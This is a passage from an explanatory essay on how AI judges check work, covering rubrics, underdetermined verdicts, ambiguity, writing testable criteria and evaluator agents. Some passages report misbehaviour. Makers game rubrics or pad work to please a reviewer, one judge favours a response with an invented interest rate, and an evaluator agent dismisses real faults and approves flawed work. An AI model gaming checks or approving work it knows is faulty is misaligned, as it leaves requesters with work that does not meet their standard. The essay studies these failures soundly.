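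Criteria written by a model can make a checker too strict. When Opus 5.5 wrote 12 checks per system from the inventory alone, Sonnet passed only about 4% of the correct reports. Nearly all the checks those reports failed required things that weren't part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The judges, who had been too lenient about omissions without criteria, now rejected almost everything, and they didn't apply the requester's standard in either case.

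*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across seven judge models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each judge had to pick the response people preferred in each of 1,147 pairs. The judges were right 39% to 57% of the time with no rubric, 47% to 60% with a rubric they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% with one written by people. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers selected pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap on ordinary work is probably smaller.

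A reasonable-looking standard can reverse a verdict. In one of their examples, a user wanted to know what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the missing rate. The model's own rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response with a made-up rate of 3%, which was the answer the human annotators most wanted to reject.

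### When the criteria pull in different directions

A list of criteria may still leave the judge to decide which ones matter most. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Response B gives one short recommendation. Each response passes two of the rubric's four criteria.

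| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total score** | | | **A 0.70, B 0.30** | **A 0.30, B 0.70** |

A wins under the first weighting and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner, even if the judge scores each criterion accurately.

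Pan and colleagues turn this into a test. For each criterion *k*, let *x*ₖ be +1 if A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal, and let *w*ₖ be the criterion's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A's lead over B is then:

lead = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The test finds A's smallest and largest lead over B under any permitted weighting. The rubric supports A if both are above zero and B if both are below zero. Otherwise it supports neither, and a judge that names a winner must have added a premise that isn't in the rubric.

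In the travel example, if *s* is the combined weight of the first two criteria, A's lead is *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. As *s* runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the lead runs from −0.4 to +0.4. Because that range includes zero, neither response wins. If the requester had added that those two criteria must make up at least 60% of the score, the smallest lead would be +0.2 and A would win. A response that is at least as good on every criterion and better on one wins under any weighting that gives every criterion some weight, so nobody needs to discuss weights in that case. A program can run the whole test once it has the scores. Without a rubric, the judge has to choose both the criteria and their weights.

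Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner without stating the extra premise. To find out how often judges do this, they generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions, each judged on five pass-or-fail criteria. They told the judges which answer had done better on each criterion, so misreading the answers could not explain a wrong verdict. They also gave the judges a complete rule, which allowed them to pick an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and banned weights, priorities and majority votes. In 1,345 of the pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion, so the only correct verdict was "underdetermined".

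Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, made no errors on pairs outside the 1,345 conflicts. On the conflicts, they named an unsupported winner between 9% of the time (Mistral Small 24B) and 81% of the time (GLM-4 9B), for a total of 2,233 unsupported winners. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the models chose the same answer again in only 577 of those cases. In all 577, they chose the answer that had won more criteria, even though the rule banned deciding by majority vote. In the other cases, their choice depended on which answer came first.

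Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when there was a rule to follow. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts, and they still picked a winner when the rule supported one. So a capable judge can apply a rule for conflicts, but it needs to be given one.

Researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, the text of the answers and asked for 400 judgments on pairs where the criteria conflicted. With an explicit rule for trade-offs, it never named a winner. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it named one 176 times, even though its own assessment of the criteria showed the conflict every time. In 119 of those cases, or 29.8% of the 400, it stated no premise that would justify the choice. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. The researchers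 also chose the conflicts deliberately, so the 29.8% is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday work.

A judge can reasonably name a winner when people need a choice, as they often do. Some prompts explicitly let the judge decide how to weigh the criteria. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of rubrics for model judges, uses one that lists the criteria and then tells the judge, "Use your judgment to weigh the ones that matter". This becomes a problem when someone later assumes the verdict follows from the rubric, when it actually depended on the model giving brevity more weight than cost.

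### One word, several meanings

Even a judge that follows a perfect rule has to decide what each criterion means. Pan and colleagues also tried their rule on 23 pairs of responses that four people had rated for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. All four agreed that, in every pair, each response was better than the other on at least one criterion, so the rule again required "underdetermined". GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. It followed the rule in all 16, but it had scored the criteria differently from the people, and by its own scores one response won.

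*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a general version of this problem. Ambiguity collapse happens when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what they meant. In the paper's example, a hiring manager gives a model a stack of CVs and asks for the most qualified candidate. "Qualified" could mean productive, good at leading people or likely to fit into the team. The model may choose based on whichever signs of quality are most salient and confidently return a name. The manager takes this as an objective assessment, although another equally defensible meaning could have produced a different name.

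They distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. The price overview could have both problems. "Competitors" is ambiguous because it could mean companies that sell the same product or companies that want the same customers. "Recent prices" is vague because no particular day separates recent from old. A definition can settle which companies count, but a vague term may have borderline cases even when defined. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to look for library books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is an obvious borderline case, and a plain yes or no hides that the answer required judgment.

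People also often decide what an ambiguous word means, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in three ways: one model applies its reading to a huge number of cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it. They add that agreement between models could make this worse, because if every model reads "qualified" the same way, users may never find out that the word had another meaning.

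Their paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often any of this happens or how much harm it does. But there is some evidence that the problem would remain even if a judge learned the average person's reading of a term. In another test, with no model involved, Pan and colleagues applied their rule to people's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and compared the results with the same people's overall preferences. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule contradicted the person's preference 16 times. When the researchers replaced each person's scores with the average of three other people's, it did so 780 times (29%). Other people's scores were a poor substitute for the person's own, perhaps because those people read the words differently or saw different things in the responses.

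### What the maker gets back

A maker that has to revise its work needs to know what would have passed. Suppose an AI system submits the price overview and a reviewer with no criteria fails it for lacking depth. The system adds six more competitors, and the next review fails it for being too long. Both complaints are reasonable, but the maker couldn't have predicted either and can't tell whether a third version will draw another. It may end up adapting to the reviewer's tastes, making the overview longer and better formatted if the reviewer is easily impressed by length and formatting.

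Whether work passes may also depend on which model judges it. Asgari and colleagues tested a common compromise, in which the judge rates a report from 1 to 5 on how well grounded, complete and useful it is. When a report needed a 5 to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%. With the hand-written checks, all three passed between 96% and 100% of the correct reports. Changing the pass mark also changed the verdicts. Sonnet passed none of the reports with a missing finding when the pass mark was 5, 58% at 4 and 96% at 3.

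Without written criteria, a verdict is hard to reproduce. Companies replace their models every few months, and an auditor who reruns last year's check on this year's model may get a different result with no way to tell which one was right. A single model's settings can also matter. In Lin's study, the judges' reasoning effort made almost no difference when they had the official answers. Without the answers, GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed more from those of the full marking scheme at low effort than at high effort.

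Contesting a verdict is even harder, because an objection has to point to a standard that the checker misapplied. If the standard is unwritten, a maker whose work fails can only ask for another opinion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this with the law. In an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a judge consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. ChatGPT can answer either way, depending on the prompt. A court would normally compare the possible definitions and publish its reasons for choosing one, which lawyers can then challenge on appeal.

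### When judges do well without a rubric

Experts often judge well without a checklist, and there is good evidence that a checklist can hinder them. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to assess AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had done each task at three levels of quality, using prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and so on. On some tasks, the lawyers scored each piece against a detailed rubric written by legal experts, and on others they chose which of two pieces they preferred.

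The preferences put the three levels in nearly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. In individual comparisons, the lawyers favoured the better piece 66.9% of the time without the rubric and 54.2% with it. They also worked faster without the rubric, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment compared with 4.7. Direct comparison had the same advantage with eight model judges.

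Some of this advantage may come from length, because the better pieces also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues ran 300 further comparisons in which they reversed which piece was longer, and estimated that length is associated with about 66% of the margin by which the lawyers' preferences beat chance. Preferring longer pieces isn't necessarily a bias, since careful legal work often takes more words. Also, the rubrics may not have been written to detect the differences the researchers had created, since two pieces from different levels received the same score on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

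The bigger limitation for anyone who has to accept or reject work is that the lawyers were comparing pieces of work. A lawyer can correctly prefer one memo to another when neither is fit to send to a client. Deciding whether a memo passes requires a minimum standard, which a preference doesn't supply. Yang and colleagues note that rubrics remain useful when people need to know why one piece of work did better.

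Models can also judge individual pieces of work well without criteria, as Asgari and colleagues found in a second experiment. They used 160 AI-written answers and summaries from the public RAGTruth dataset, half of which human annotators had found faithful to their sources. With no criteria, the judge passed 80.6% of the faithful texts and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks written by Opus, it caught 95.0% of the unfaithful texts but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. On this evenly split set, the share of passed texts that were faithful rose only from about 87% to 89%.

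The most damaging check banned any inference beyond what the source directly supports. Answering a question from several passages takes some light inference, which the annotators had accepted, so the judge came closer to their standard without the written criteria than with them. In the cloud reports, by contrast, the judges missed a requirement for completeness that their instructions did not mention. A model can guess that a summary should not contradict its source, because most readers would expect that. It has less basis for guessing how complete a security report must be, because that depends on who ordered it.

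Lin's exam questions suggest that a model can also judge without written criteria by working out the standard itself. Without the official answer key, the judges still separated the better answers from the worse on a mathematics question and one civics question, because they could solve these themselves. On questions where they needed the key, the gaps between answers shrank to about a third of what they had been with it.

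A rubric usually helps models mark essays, but it may not need to be detailed. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models from 2024 rate 12,100 essays from an English-language test. Three of them came closer to the experts' ratings with a rubric than without one, but a 78-word summary of the rubric worked almost as well as the full 375-word version. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did best with no rubric. Models have probably been trained on enough marked essays to need only a short description of a good one. Detail can still help. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), agreement with human markers on one essay question fell from 0.638 to 0.561 when researchers replaced a detailed rubric with a generic one.

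Splitting a standard into parts can also reduce a judge's agreement with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared a single overall judgment of how well a response followed instructions with separate judgments on several criteria. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 for the overall judgment and 0.167 for the separate ones, and a Llama model's fell from 0.470 to 0.166. The study attributes much of the drop to how the separate scores were combined, a rubric flaw that can't affect a judge working without a rubric.

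Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tried to save checklists for the cases that need them. They ran each judge ten times and used a checklist only when its verdicts varied. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when the judges compared two responses, but in none when they scored single responses. Human experts had agreed only weakly on how to score those single responses, so there may not have been much of a shared standard for a checklist to capture. The method also misses consistent errors, because a judge that makes the same mistake all ten times never triggers the checklist.

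How much people agree with one another seems to matter even when the judges have a rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on the same answers to cultural questions. On answer quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

A requester therefore often doesn't need written criteria when choosing between two drafts, or when the only worry is a mistake any careful reader would object to. A capable judge with access to the sources might well notice that the price overview misquotes a competitor. But it has no reason to fail an overview that leaves out the competitor the manager is worried about, unless someone has told it which companies the overview must cover.

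## Writing criteria that a checker can apply

A manager who wants a price overview to cover a particular competitor can name that competitor in the request, and any checker can then see whether the overview covers it. The manager's other standards for a good overview are harder to write down, because the wording of each has to mean the same thing to the manager, the maker and the checker.

### One criterion at a time

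A usable criterion tests one thing, has a yes-or-no answer, names the evidence that settles it, and fixes any outside reference, such as a date, a source or a version. "The prices are recent and well sourced" does none of these. Two criteria can replace it:

- Every price in the overview carries a date no earlier than 1 November 2026.
- Every price links to a page on the competitor's own site, and that page shows the same price when the checker opens it.

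A checker can answer the question about dates by reading the overview, and the question about sources by reading the linked pages. If the overview fails, its maker learns whether to update the prices or find better links.

Zhang and colleagues describe similar rules for the human-written rubrics in *RubricBench*. Each rubric has between two and ten yes-or-no items, usually four to six, and each item contains one constraint. The rubric writers saw only the instruction, not the responses, so they couldn't tailor an item to a response they liked. They also included requirements that the instruction only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them.

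Judges often miss the exact grade on a graded scale. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for checking work against rubrics and reports a test on 100 invented chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% on four graded criteria, where it was usually within one step of the right grade. That may be close enough for ranking chatbots, but one step can decide whether a piece of work passes. Because only one criterion was yes-or-no, the difference may have arisen because accuracy was easier to judge than qualities such as naturalness.

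Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that a good impression on one doesn't spill over to the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay marking, provides some support for this, as separate requests halved the spillover in an exploratory test.

### Vetoes, weights and missing evidence

A set of criteria needs a rule for turning the answers into a verdict, since a rubric without one can leave the result open. Autorubric calculates a weighted score. Work earns a criterion's weight by meeting it, and some criteria carry penalties for specific faults:

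score = (weights earned − penalties) ÷ total positive weight

The software then limits the result to between 0 and 1. A weighted score suits qualities that can make up for one another, but some failures shouldn't be offset by strengths elsewhere. If eight criteria have equal weight, a program that leaks customers' data but meets the other seven criteria scores 7 ÷ 8, or about 88%. The criterion about leaks should be a veto, so that a program that leaks data fails regardless of its other scores.

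Judges don't always apply a veto. One human rubric in *RubricBench* required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge wrote that both responses failed the NFL requirement, then picked the one that met four of the five items. In another case, the judge chose a response for its better explanation, even after writing that it lacked the complete code the rubric required. It is safer to have the judge assess each criterion and let a program apply the vetoes and weights.

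Making every criterion a veto also means that a checker rejects more good work. Suppose it wrongly fails good work on each criterion 2% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It then rejects about 15% of good work with eight vetoes (1 − 0.98⁸) and about 42% with 27.

The checker may also lack the evidence to assess a criterion. Autorubric lets the judge answer "cannot assess" and offers four ways to handle that answer: SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL. SKIP leaves the criterion out of the calculation, and the others give it a preset value. The choice can change the verdict. If work meets three of five equally weighted criteria and the judge cannot assess the other two, it scores 100% under SKIP and 60% under ZERO. A maker could improve its score under SKIP by withholding evidence.

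### From "a good CSV export" to eight criteria

In an invented example, the owner of a small online shop asks an AI system to "add a good CSV export" to the page that lists orders. A CSV file stores a table as plain text, with commas between the columns. Whoever writes the criteria should first ask what the file is for. The owner explains that a bookkeeper will open each month's orders in Excel, and that an earlier export garbled the name "Zoë" and shifted the columns whenever a customer's name contained a comma.

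The criteria need fixed data, so the owner approves a set of invented orders called test set 1. It includes customers named "Zoë" and "Smith, Jones & Co." and an order with the note "=2+3", which Excel would treat as a formula. Each criterion below replaces a faulty first wording.

| | First wording | Fault | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The export is easy to find and works | Tests two things | A user can download a CSV file from the orders page in at most two clicks | The checker's own clicks in the running program |
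| 2 | The file contains orders | Too loose: one order would pass | With the page filtered to March 2026, the file contains every order from that month once and no others | Order numbers in the file and in test set 1 |
| 3 | The file is identical to the sample file | Too strict: a different column order would fail | The date, customer, note, total and status of each order match the database | A program that compares columns by name |
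| 4 | The file works in Excel | Doesn't fix the version or define "works" | Excel 2024 displays "Zoë" correctly when the user double-clicks the file | The opened file |
| 5 | The export is secure | Has no clear limits | Excel 2024 does not calculate a note that begins with an equals sign | The note "=2+3" in the opened file |
| 6 | The developer has tested large exports | Relies on the maker's word | An export of 50,000 test orders finishes within 30 seconds on the test server | The checker's own timing |
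| 7 | The code calls the existing login function | Prescribes a method | A browser that is not logged in cannot download any order data | The checker's own attempt |
| 8 | The help page explains the export well | Depends on taste | The help page states which orders the file includes | The text of the help page |

The owner will reject any work that fails criterion 2, 3, 5 or 7, and any that meets fewer than three of the other four. Criteria 3 and 5 can conflict. Putting an apostrophe in front of "=2+3" is a common way to stop Excel from calculating it, which meets criterion 5, but the note then no longer matches the database, which breaks criterion 3. The owner gives criterion 5 priority and decides that an apostrophe added for this purpose doesn't count as a mismatch under criterion 3.

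The owner also needs a rule for missing evidence. If the test server is down, the checker can't assess criterion 6, but work that meets the other seven criteria passes whether or not it meets that one. Criterion 5 is a veto, so if the checker can't assess it because it has no copy of Excel, the verdict on otherwise good work has to be "cannot assess".

A short trial can then expose remaining faults in the criteria. The owner tries them on a correct export, a correct export with its columns reordered, the program as it was before the change, and an export that mishandles commas. The first two should pass and the last two should fail. If any verdict is wrong, somebody rewrites the criterion responsible before the real work arrives.

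### Too loose and too strict

Like a software test, a criterion can be too loose and pass bad work, or too strict and fail a correct solution. Correcting one fault often causes the other, since the obvious cure for a loose check is to demand an exact match. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, measured both faults in checking programs written by language models. Their system has a model write a program for each task before anyone attempts it, without access to a correct solution. The instructions include nine rules, which in plain words are:

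1. Work out what the task expects from the task itself, not from a remembered solution.
2. Judge results the checker can observe, and leave the method to the maker.
3. Fail work that does nothing, does only part of the job or merely claims success.
4. Pass correct work that differs in wording, order or format.
5. Never write a check that always passes, always fails or hides an error.
6. Don't look up official answers or tests.
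7. Handle missing or malformed input, and always deliver a checking program.
8. Use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong.
9. Before finishing, confirm that the program is in the right place, loads and has the required entry point.

Rule 8 is the most useful for anyone who writes criteria. For each check, the writer asks whether a correct solution in a different form would pass. For example, if a program must reject a negative age, the check should look for the right type of error, not particular wording in the message.

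The model also gets a list of the evidence its program will have. If that evidence can't settle whether a requirement was met, the model must leave the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a substitute. When a record of the final state can settle a question, that record overrides whatever the maker said in conversation.

Two of the cases Zhang and colleagues describe involve loose checks. In a customer-service task, a checker written without these instructions accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database recorded no identity check. In a task to locate damage in a plate, another such checker accepted a placeholder that always answered "the centre". The Veritas checker tested the placeholder with damage at known points and rejected it.

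An airline task shows how a check becomes too strict. The model had to work out how many free bags a customer could take. No basic-economy booking in the database included a bag, so the model inferred that the allowance was zero and wrote a check that failed a correct booking with one bag. But the database recorded what travellers had booked, not what the airline allowed. With a library of rules from other tasks, the model found that the allowance depended on membership and wrote a check that accepted the booking.

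The researchers scored the checkers by their agreement with official verdicts, corrected for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A missing verdict counted as an error. On 58 customer-service tasks, the full system scored 0.787. Without the nine rules, it scored 0.250, well below the 0.563 of the same coding agent without any of the additions. The model had extra information about what to check but no instruction to keep the checks loose, so it wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. On 138 bug-fixing tasks, removing the rules lowered the score by only 0.032.

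Even with the rules, the checkers were too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. The rules may matter less for strong models. When both systems used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on three benchmarks and tied on two.

Loosening a check can also look safer than it is. In a task about protein sequences, two checkers required an exact match with a guessed answer and rejected the correct solution. The Veritas checkers tested only the format and whether each listed position held the right kind of amino acid, and they judged all seven samples correctly. But the six wrong samples were all missing or damaged answers. None was a well-formed answer listing positions that held the right amino acid but were not the correct ones, which would have passed.

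### Testing the rubric as an instrument

A well-written rubric can still produce bad scores. *PReMISE*, a paper by researchers at Amazon, treats a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, because the same judge measures something different when given a different rubric. In one of its examples, a judge whose rubric asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30.

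The researchers test a rubric in four ways:

- **Structure.** Three models vote on whether each criterion measures one behaviour, has no contradictory conditions, can be answered from the material supplied, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies.
- **Reliability.** The researchers compare different judges, repeated runs of one judge, and scores before and after a paraphrase of the rubric.
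- **Fit with people.** They check whether the rubric helps a judge predict which of two responses people preferred.
- **Resistance to cheating.** One model writes a response meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. If the judge gives it a high score, another model, which doesn't know the score, decides whether it really is a cheat.

In these tests of rubrics from six methods, which used four collections of human preferences, no method came first on every measure. The rubrics that produced the most agreement among judges were not the hardest to cheat.

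The tests also suggest ways to improve rubrics. Dropping criteria that didn't favour the response people preferred raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Many pairs of responses differ in length, for example, but people prefer the longer one only about half the time, so a criterion about length does little to help a judge choose. To make rubrics harder to cheat, the researchers had a model rewrite criteria, for instance to state what not to reward or to cap the score when something essential was missing. They kept a rewrite only if it reduced successful cheating without much loss of reliability. The success rate of cheating fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed. More than a third of attempts still worked, so a maker that can see the rubric and is trying to exploit it remains a problem.

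### Criteria that never reach the rubric

Tests like these examine criteria that somebody has already included. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studies criteria that get left out. Its tasks come from due diligence, the review of documents before a business deal. Senior practitioners had written between 58 and 73 criteria for each of four tasks kept out of the system's development. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol propose criteria from the instructions and documents alone, then compared them with the practitioners' criteria.

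The model produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, which covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. That is too many for a practical rubric, so the system ranked the candidates without access to the experts' list. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria, while a ranking made using that list covered the full 87.6% with 60 candidates. On a task about choosing a software vendor, the model found 63 of the experts' 73 criteria, but only 23 of those were in the top 60.

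The system ranked a candidate highly if it resembled many others, assuming that important requirements would come up repeatedly. But similar candidates tend to cover the same requirement, so near-duplicates filled the top of the list and requirements that came up once ranked low. The gap is therefore better evidence about this ranking method than about selection in general. Still, having a model prune the list did worse than leaving it unpruned, so there was no easy fix. Anyone shortening a long list of criteria would do well to merge the duplicates first and look at the rare items before discarding them.

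Searching for criteria in a new way increased coverage more than generating more candidates in the same ways. Going through the contracts clause by clause, following a name from one document to another, and tracing a stated fact each added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates added at most 1.5. For example, a narrative might mention seven retention bonuses worth $1.85 million while a schedule lists six worth $1.775 million, and only someone comparing the two documents would think to require an explanation of the difference.

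The figures are provisional. They cover only four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol both proposed the criteria and decided which of them matched the experts', with no person checking its decisions.

### Who writes the criteria

The requester is the natural person to write the criteria, because only the requester knows what the work is for. On *RubricBench*, judges did far better with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves. This may be because the generated rubrics had different criteria. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched none of the human ones. In one example, a user wanted Java code to convert "all the cases" of one database language into another. The human rubric required the response to admit that this was impossible and to define what it would cover. The model's rubric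 required particular programming libraries and treated the full conversion as possible, so an honest response failed and a misleading one passed.

Using more compute to sample additional rubrics of its own didn't make Gemini 3 Flash more accurate. Its accuracy stayed near 57%, compared with 75.4% when it was given two human criteria and 85.3% with up to eight.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) got more favourable results when they had five models from 2024 write criteria for conversations, summaries and general instructions. The models saw only a description of the task, yet between 67% and 92% of each model's distinct criteria corresponded to ones that people had written. But many of these were broad qualities that are easy to name, such as coherence and fluency. Each model applied its own criteria consistently, but different models agreed much less with one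 another. The models also judged specialist material poorly, even when people supplied the criteria. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations and instructions, but below 0.3 on biomedical summaries.

*RubricRAG* (2026) makes the same distinction in medicine, where models captured the general intent of human rubrics but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Showing a model human rubrics for similar questions helped. A careless rubric can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, cites a test in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

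Models are more useful for writing a first draft of the criteria, which the requester then edits. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people use a tool that suggested criteria for checking a model's output. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said the tool's suggestions cured writer's block. Participants still deleted some suggestions and wanted to stay in control.

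#### A planner

When several AI agents share a job, the agent that divides it up can also write the checks. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, VeriMAP. Its planner splits a task into steps and writes acceptance checks for each one, in Python where possible and in plain language otherwise. A smaller model carries out each step, and the result must pass every check. After three failed attempts, the planner makes a new plan.

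The researchers compared this with a system whose checker had tools and each step's instruction, but no separate criteria. The table gives their reported rates of false accepts and false rejects with GPT-4.1 as the planner.

| Tasks | False accepts: planner's checks | False accepts: instruction only | False rejects: planner's checks | False rejects: instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several articles | 21.2% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
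| Simple programs | 2.1% | 13.5% | 18.6% | 0.7% |
| Hard programs | 23.0% | 71.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| School mathematics | 6.4% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 55.4% | 65.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

On the hard programs, the system with only instructions solved 28.4% of the tasks and had a false-accept rate of 71.6%. These add up to 100%, which suggests that the rates are shares of all tasks and that its checker passed every wrong program. VeriMAP solved 40.5%. If its rates are also shares of all tasks, its planner's checks were stricter, but they still passed about two-fifths of the wrong programs and failed about half of the right ones.

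One olympiad problem asked for a value of *x* that could never solve an equation, whatever the value of *a*. VeriMAP and the system with an instruction-only checker both proposed 2 and −2, because both values make a denominator zero. The instruction-only checker looked at the denominator and approved the answer. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that put each value back into the original equation, and this showed that −2 is always a solution. VeriMAP then tried again and correctly answered 2.

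However, if the planner misreads the request, the maker and the checks will share its mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker planner may write worse checks.

#### The maker and the checker together

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which the maker and the checker agree on the criteria before work starts. It began as an attempt to get better-looking web pages from Claude. "Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, so the engineer wrote four criteria:

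- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices or relies on templates and stock components.
- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast and typography are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can find what they need and complete tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality. The generator and evaluator agents both received the criteria, and the evaluator also received scored examples that reflected the engineer's taste. The evaluator used each page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique, and then the generator tried again. They repeated this for 5 to 15 rounds.

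Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first pages Claude made with the criteria were better than those it made without them. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" had the side effect of making the pages look more alike. Scores generally rose over the rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one, so the criteria hadn't captured everything the engineer liked.

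The engineer then applied the idea to whole applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It kept the specification general because a wrong technical detail would have carried over into everything built on it. The generator worked in stages called sprints. Before writing any code for a sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify success. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed on a contract. These contracts were detailed. The one for the third sprint had 27 criteria for one part of a program for making video games. The evaluator tested the running application and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed.

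Even with written criteria, the evaluator was too lenient in early runs. It found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable, and some bugs still got through in features the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly.

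For the game maker, the engineer compared one run of the full system with one run of a single agent. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the full system's game was playable but cost more than 20 times as much to build. This is one engineer's account, not a controlled experiment. The full system added a planner, contracts and an evaluator together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the contracts contributed. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the engineer dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the work once at the end. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model could handle reliably alone.

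### Criteria change once people see the work

Whoever writes the criteria will probably want to change them after seeing some results. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift". The nine people in their study graded a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. Five of them wanted new criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass it if most of the items were proper nouns. Others couldn't decide whether "Nike" should count when the tweet said "#Nike", and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

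The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved this, because people were adapting their criteria to what the model produced.

Some of that adaptation may be a mistake. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) suggests that people who revise criteria while reading outputs may be reacting only to those outputs. Some themes became less common in their criteria at that stage, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Models that wrote criteria from outputs showed the same tendency.

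*RubricBench* avoided the danger by having people write its rubrics without looking at responses, but Shankar's participants would have missed real requirements that way. A workable compromise is to draft the criteria from the request, try them on sample outputs, revise them, and finalize them before the work to be judged arrives. One of Shankar's participants wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples first. If a fault in the criteria appears only after the real work arrives, the old verdict should stand as a verdict under the old criteria, as it did in the wing-spar analysis.

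Criteria therefore need version numbers. Suppose the shop owner sees the first CSV export and realises that the bookkeeper also needs a column for sales tax. Adding that criterion creates version 2. A pass under version 1 still holds, but it doesn't cover the tax column, so the work needs another check before anyone can say it meets version 2.

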